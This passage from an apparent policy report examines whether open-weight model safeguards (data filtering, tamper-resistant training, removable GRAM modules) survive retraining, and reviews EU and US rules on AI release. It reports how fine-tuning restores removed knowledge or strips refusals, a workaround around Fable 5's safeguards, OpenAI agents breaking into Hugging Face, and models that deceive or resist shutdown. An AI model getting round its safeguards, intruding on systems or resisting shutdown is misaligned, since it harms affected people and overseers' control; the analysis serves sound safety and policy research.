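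Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing information at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they were given the summaries. A different safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this at first. No combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied information.

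This weakness is less serious if the attacker must find the right paper himself, since he could then read it. But a model that can search the web may find papers he would not have found. Human novices search a field less well than experts do, so a filtered model might also search badly. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), nobody had tested this directly in large models.

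Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works much better for removing a whole field of science than for removing a narrow topic within one. OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-OSS, but its own researchers found the filter ineffective. Hacking, the field where open models have already become most dangerous, may be the hardest case for filtering because the ability to find flaws, whether to repair or attack them, grows out of ordinary programming skill, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3.

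### Training a model to resist changes

In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published one of the best-known methods of tamper-resistant training. During training, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful data, observes how the harmful ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. After many repetitions, an attacker should have to do far more work to restore the ability.

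Casper and colleagues found that the best of these defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked the models, although the inventors of such methods often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of hostile training. Defences that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues left the 2024 method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier evaluations had found that it resisted attacks poorly and harmed the model's knowledge or fluency.

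One possible explanation is that the training comes too late, after the model has already learned the material. Casper and colleagues suggested starting during pre-training, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, have since tried this at the Swiss university EPFL. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content, up to a fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

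The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker would need to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. "Later unlearning" means filtering followed by a standard method for suppressing knowledge after training.

| Model size (millions of weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering and later unlearning | Filtering and suppression during training |
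|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the removed medical knowledge about 20 times harder to restore in the largest model than filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. General language ability declined only slightly, though the model also lost some knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. But restoring the medical knowledge still took only 2.09 million tokens of text, which is about 1.5 million words, or 20 ordinary books. The method greatly improves a very weak defence, and might make it a strong one if the trend continued in much larger models.

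Teaching a model false information has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite biology papers to include errors, then mixed them into the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

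### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering leaves the developer with a single model that knows nothing about the subject, which is a loss to vaccine researchers. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a way to train one model and then release it with or without knowledge of particular subjects. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

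Their method, called GRAM, adds a small group of extra weights to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and its virology weights to predict the text. Training always adjusts the virology weights but often leaves the general weights unchanged, so knowledge of virology collects mainly in the virology weights. To make a public version, the developer deletes those weights and keeps the complete model for vetted users.

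Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and on four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering would have, with little effect on general performance. A single training run therefore produced a model that could be reduced to any of 16 combinations of subjects. They repeated the experiment at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM performed about as well as filtering at every size.

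GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in practice. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, so that a filter would miss many virology papers. They scored each model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model would need to do equally well, so a lower score on the removed subjects is better. On those subjects, the filtered model scored 0.85 and GRAM scored 0.60. Once a module has begun to specialise, it seems to absorb similar material even without a label. GRAM's score was still well above zero, partly because general language skill helps a model predict text on any subject.

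Roland and colleagues tested tamper resistance much less severely than *Deep Ignorance* did. They retrained their models on only about half a million tokens of the removed subject, while *Deep Ignorance* used some 600 times more. They describe this as a limited attacker and expect that a better-equipped one could partly restore the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, so the results do not show whether the models could help with a real task.

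They also did not know whether the separation would survive post-training, when a developer teaches the model to follow instructions. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to preserve it in mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. If the router keeps sending dangerous material to the same experts during post-training, those experts should store what the model learns from it. The developer then removes them from the public version.

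Modular training creates a security problem that filtering does not, because the developer still has the module it removed from the public model. If someone stole the virology module and published it, anyone with the public model could put it back without retraining. The developer would have to guard the module as carefully as a company with closed models guards a whole model.

Amodei called this research promising for open models in his July statement, published by Anthropic. His company has an interest in it, since the same method would let a closed developer sell different versions of a model to different customers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is more cautious. It says that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to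 separate cleanly.

### Why tests overstate how long a safeguard lasts

A failed attack shows only that one attacker failed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that another kind of attack could probably get more out of their models. Results also depend heavily on the settings an attacker chooses, and a researcher who hopes the defence will hold has less reason to keep looking for more effective settings. Most studies test only fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in other ways. Casper and colleagues cite safeguards that withstood one kind of change but failed against another.

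Many tests also set too hard a goal for the attacker. They count a safeguard as broken when the altered model does as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, but a real attacker only needs a model that is good enough for his purpose. This matters more as models grow, because a safeguard can look stronger at each size while the published model becomes more dangerous. Roland and colleagues note in a blog post that their larger models fell further behind unfiltered models on the removed subjects, yet still had more knowledge of them than the small models did.

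The biggest uncertainty is the cost of an attack on a frontier model. The largest language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion weights, about a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Restoring Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model took roughly 0.25 to 0.4 per cent of the computing power used to train it. If the same share applied to a language model that cost $100 million to train, undoing the filter would cost $250,000 to $400,000, enough to stop most lone attackers. But restoring Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model took only about 0.0005 per cent as much text as its original training. At that share, the cost would be about $500, or about $10,000 with suppression. The experiments differ in subject and in what they measured, so neither figure is a forecast, and little can be inferred about frontier models from small ones.

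Time also favours the attacker, because a safeguard has to withstand future tools as well as those available at release. A single failure is enough to defeat it, so a cost of $400,000 would keep out most individuals only until one rich group paid it and published the result.

Developers have reported little testing of whether safeguards survive tampering. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, one reported tests in which the developer tampered with the model, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have done more than they documented. But Casper and colleagues point out that a company has little to gain from expensive research on a safeguard that offers only limited protection.

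### Knowledge and obedience

All of this concerns people who misuse a model. A model trained without data on pathogens may still ignore its instructions, deceive its users or resist being switched off. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July relied on general skill with computers, so removing virology from their training would not have stopped them.

Filtering is also poorly suited to changing how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise scientific knowledge because only a small share of the training documents contain that knowledge. Tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on specialised facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to such behaviour to avoid it. Obedience looks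 more like a tendency than a fact, and nobody can identify a small set of documents that teaches a model to disobey.

A developer can train a model to accept correction, but the weights store the effects of that training too, so anyone who downloads the model can train the habit away, on purpose or while adapting the model to another task. Removing dangerous knowledge might limit the harm an uncontrolled agent could do, at least until it looked the information up. That would not satisfy people who want a halt because they expect developers to lose control of superintelligence, since a superintelligence could presumably work out whatever its developers had left out.

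### What would justify a more permissive rule

A durable safeguard would let more open models pass the kind of test Amodei wants, without special treatment. In the earlier example, the law allowed 5 useful answers to dangerous questions, so a developer could not publish a model that gave 40. Suppose instead that the developer had removed the dangerous knowledge during training, and that testers who retrained the model could get only 4 useful answers. The model would pass, and a regulator would have good reason to allow its publication.

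For that result to be convincing, the testers would have to be independent of the developer and have good training material, a search tool, and a budget at least as large as that of the attackers the rule is meant to stop. They would have to test the finished model after post-training, and they should judge it by what it can help someone do, not by whether it matches an unfiltered model. A safeguard that some people eventually break is still good enough if breaking it takes more resources than getting the same help elsewhere, provided that the regulator makes the comparison with help that was available at a fixed earlier date.

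Experiments on increasingly large models, up to perhaps 100 billion weights, would be especially informative. If the cost of restoring dangerous knowledge rose faster than the cost of training, filtering or suppression might eventually make publication reasonably safe. If larger models could relearn the subject from a few papers, even extensive filtering would help little, because the danger would lie in the model's ability to learn.

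Decisions about release could also differ by subject. A regulator might let a developer publish a model if independent testers could not restore the pathogen knowledge filtered out of it, but still require a delay if the model was good at hacking. This would fit the evidence better than a single rule for all open weights, since filtering looks most promising in biology.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it is far too early to dismiss such safeguards, and that open developers should invest in them as seriously as in releasing models. This is a good reason to fund the research, but a weak reason to publish a dangerous model before the research has succeeded. Developers mostly lack a commercial reason to pay for the work at present, and a rule that allowed publication once a safeguard had passed independent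 tests would give them one.

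## What governments have done

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open models from some duties, but imposes the full set on any developer whose model could cause large-scale harm. The United States has no comparable law. By December 2026 it had several state laws that mainly require disclosure and a voluntary federal testing plan. It had also set a precedent with an emergency order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days.

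### The European exemption

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer is exempt from the first two duties, but not the last two, if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

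The Act's preamble justifies the difference on the grounds that anyone can examine a published model, so extra documents about it add less, but the weights reveal little about the training data. Being able to inspect a dangerous model does not make it safe, so the exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a licence does not count as free and open-source if some commercial users need a separate one. Kimi K3's licence therefore probably does not qualify, since the largest companies selling access to the model need an agreement with Moonshot.

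The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per weight per token, a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, it would need 9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk.

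That power to designate matters for open models because Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open models of early 2026, would fall outside the presumption at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

Developers of systemic-risk models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before publication and on warning the companies that build on the models, because open models are hard to monitor after release.

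Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its developer to withdraw it from the European market. Withdrawing a published model would stop its official distribution but would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

The rules also do little about people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act therefore depends on the original developer to anticipate what others will do to the weights.

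### American policy before 2026

In 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to study powerful models with public weights. In its July 2024 report, the agency advised the government not to restrict them at that time. It found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were necessary, or that they never would be. It recommended that officials collect evidence on the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to restrict access if a model crossed them.

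This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, when researchers knew of little added danger from open models. But the advice depended on continued monitoring. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and no later federal rule set thresholds for publishing weights. The hacking results for GLM-5.3 in 2026 were the kind of evidence the agency had wanted officials to prepare for.

The Biden administration took a similar approach to exports. Its January 2025 rule controlled the export of the most advanced closed models' weights but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts. The exclusion was consistent with American export rules, which generally do not cover technology that is already public, but it also meant that a company could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the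 rule.

### California's dispute over shutdown

California came closest to holding developers responsible for what others did with their model weights. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown".

Open developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill's original shutdown requirement covered all copies and derivatives of a model, without clearly excluding those the developer did not hold. Wiener amended the bill, and the version the legislature passed in August 2024 required developers to be able to stop only the training, models and derivatives they controlled. Some critics were not satisfied, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that month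 that the requirement would make programmers hesitate to build on open models that might disappear.

The final text supports Wiener on this point, because a developer that published its weights would not have had to switch off anyone else's copy. But open developers would have faced a much heavier burden from another part of the bill, which forbade them to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a cheaply altered version of it, would cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm. An open developer could not have relied on filters to meet that standard.

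Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### The state laws that followed

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but replaces the ban on dangerous releases with disclosure requirements. Developers above the threshold must report on each frontier model they deploy and on serious incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

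SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It counts letting others use, modify or copy a model as deployment, so publishing the weights triggers the same report as selling access. The one allowance is that large developers have to describe their protections against theft only for unreleased weights, since the requirement would make no sense for published ones.

The law also contains a simple test of marginal risk. It does not count the danger from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival's earlier release, which prevents each release from raising the baseline for the next.

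The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and closely follows California's SB 53, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. It imposes the same duties on developers of open and closed models.

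Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes the New York law, the Illinois law and a Massachusetts bill as successively stronger measures that Anthropic backed. It mentions no exemption for open weights in the Illinois law.

The high computing threshold in the California and New York laws probably matters more to open developers than any other provision. Training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the laws begin to apply. An American company could have to comply with these laws while a Chinese developer published a model that was nearly as capable but not covered by California's law.

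### The suspension of Fable 5

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes.

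Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without such a workaround, and that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government gave the public no evidence against its account.

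The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Anthropic's customers never received the weights, so it was not obvious that access counted as an export. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

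People who want government control of frontier AI can point out that the government took two of the world's most capable models out of use within hours, with a single letter and no new law. A state that can do this could presumably also enforce the result of a safety test. Supporters of open weights can cite the same episode as a warning, because Anthropic's customers lost a product they had paid for over a dispute they had no part in. An American hospital lost access just as a foreign one did. Anyone running an open model on their own machines could have kept using it.

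Both are right, because one company held the only authorised copies, which made the order effective and left customers vulnerable. The episode also supports a demand for better procedure. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

OpenAI had a milder experience soon afterwards. At the administration's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI tested it. Lau and colleagues report that a White House official told reporters companies needed no permission to release a model. Nolan nevertheless describes OpenAI as having been forced to delay, and after what had happened to Anthropic, a company had good reason to treat a request as an order.

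### The debate over banning Chinese models

K3's debut in July revived an older argument within the administration. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios, lists measures that officials had discussed since 2025. The Commerce Department could have put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and intelligence officials could have issued a security warning. Officials also discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed that the models were secure and accepted liability for any failure.

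In July, senior officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After Silicon Valley protested, they backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

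Officials could still discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, a source told Axios that the administration was relying on government purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure. Dean Ball, whom The Decoder describes as an OpenAI strategist, had predicted that officials would create just enough legal uncertainty to make banks and other regulated businesses avoid the models.

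### The voluntary testing plan

Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models ten days before the Fable order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits America's lead partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Companies may volunteer a model for review, and the government then has access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

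The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but it did not publish the document or the measures it would use (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials briefed the leading companies privately the next day, and the resulting news reports differed about which open models were exempt.

The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the US tests. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* described an exemption for open-weight models in general, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, emphasised the exemption of American open models and said that only closed American models with the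 most advanced hacking abilities were covered. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it added that other open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. The reports are compatible if the framework exempted all open models at first, but nobody outside the meeting could check this against the text.

The exemption was of limited value to Chinese developers. The programme was voluntary, so Moonshot could have declined to take part. American officials could also test published weights without a developer's cooperation, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3, though too late to delay its release. Exempting American open models was a bigger concession, since officials could have asked Meta or Nvidia for access before publication.

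Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. That is more consistent than the administration's position. A model that is good enough at hacking to need a review when a company sells access to it needs one no less when the company gives it away. Five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing of the most advanced American models. They warned that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" could make Chinese alternatives look more predictable, according to The Business Times. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, answered such demands in general terms, telling a conference that regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

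### Congress by December

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models without restricting the release of any model. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to identify barriers to adopting American open models and publish assessments of open models from China and other adversaries, covering data security, censorship and any help they give with weapons. It would also compare their cost and performance with those of American models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes this as publicising the risks of Chinese models. A fair comparison would be useful to buyers, but the bill requires risk assessments only for foreign models, and American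 open models can be misused in the same way.

The main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have made frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue hire licensed auditors every six months. The developers would have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have suspended for three years state laws on how companies build AI.

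The bill they introduced on 23 July would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. It would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

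Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI that helps to build its successors. Democrats had won both chambers in November's elections and would take control in January, so she needed Republican support less, although a Republican president could still veto the bill.

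The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. It could reopen the dispute over California's SB 1047 about whether such a duty covers copies on other people's computers. No open developer could meet a duty that did. If the duty covered only the developer's own copies, as SB 1047's eventually did, an open developer could comply easily, but the public copies would keep running.

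### Whether any of this is a halt

The table compares the main rules. It also includes the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which had not become law, because the bill deals directly with open weights.

| Rule | Trigger | Acts on training or release | Treatment of open weights | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model; full duties on systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Both | Fewer documents required, unless the model poses systemic risk | Yes, on the European market, but not copies already downloaded |
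| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Both | No exemption; shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls | Would have forbidden unreasonably dangerous releases |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also need revenue above $500 million | Mainly release | Same duties as closed models | No |
| Fable 5 order | Officials' security concern about two named models | Access after release | Did not apply | Yes, because Anthropic hosted both |
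| Federal testing plan | Advanced hacking ability | Release | Reportedly exempt | No, it is voluntary |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (pending) | Open models, American or from adversary countries | Neither; acts on adoption | Promotes American ones and reports on foreign ones | No |

None of these rules amounts to a halt, because none limits how capable a model a company may train. SB 1047 would have set conditions for training, but a company that met them could have trained a model of any size. The Fable order left Anthropic free to keep developing the models it had withdrawn. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill in Congress to outlaw superintelligence would be a halt, but it had not become law.

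In December, the limits on AI training with the most support in Congress applied to China. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties wanted chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them remotely to Chinese users. It would not limit training by American companies.
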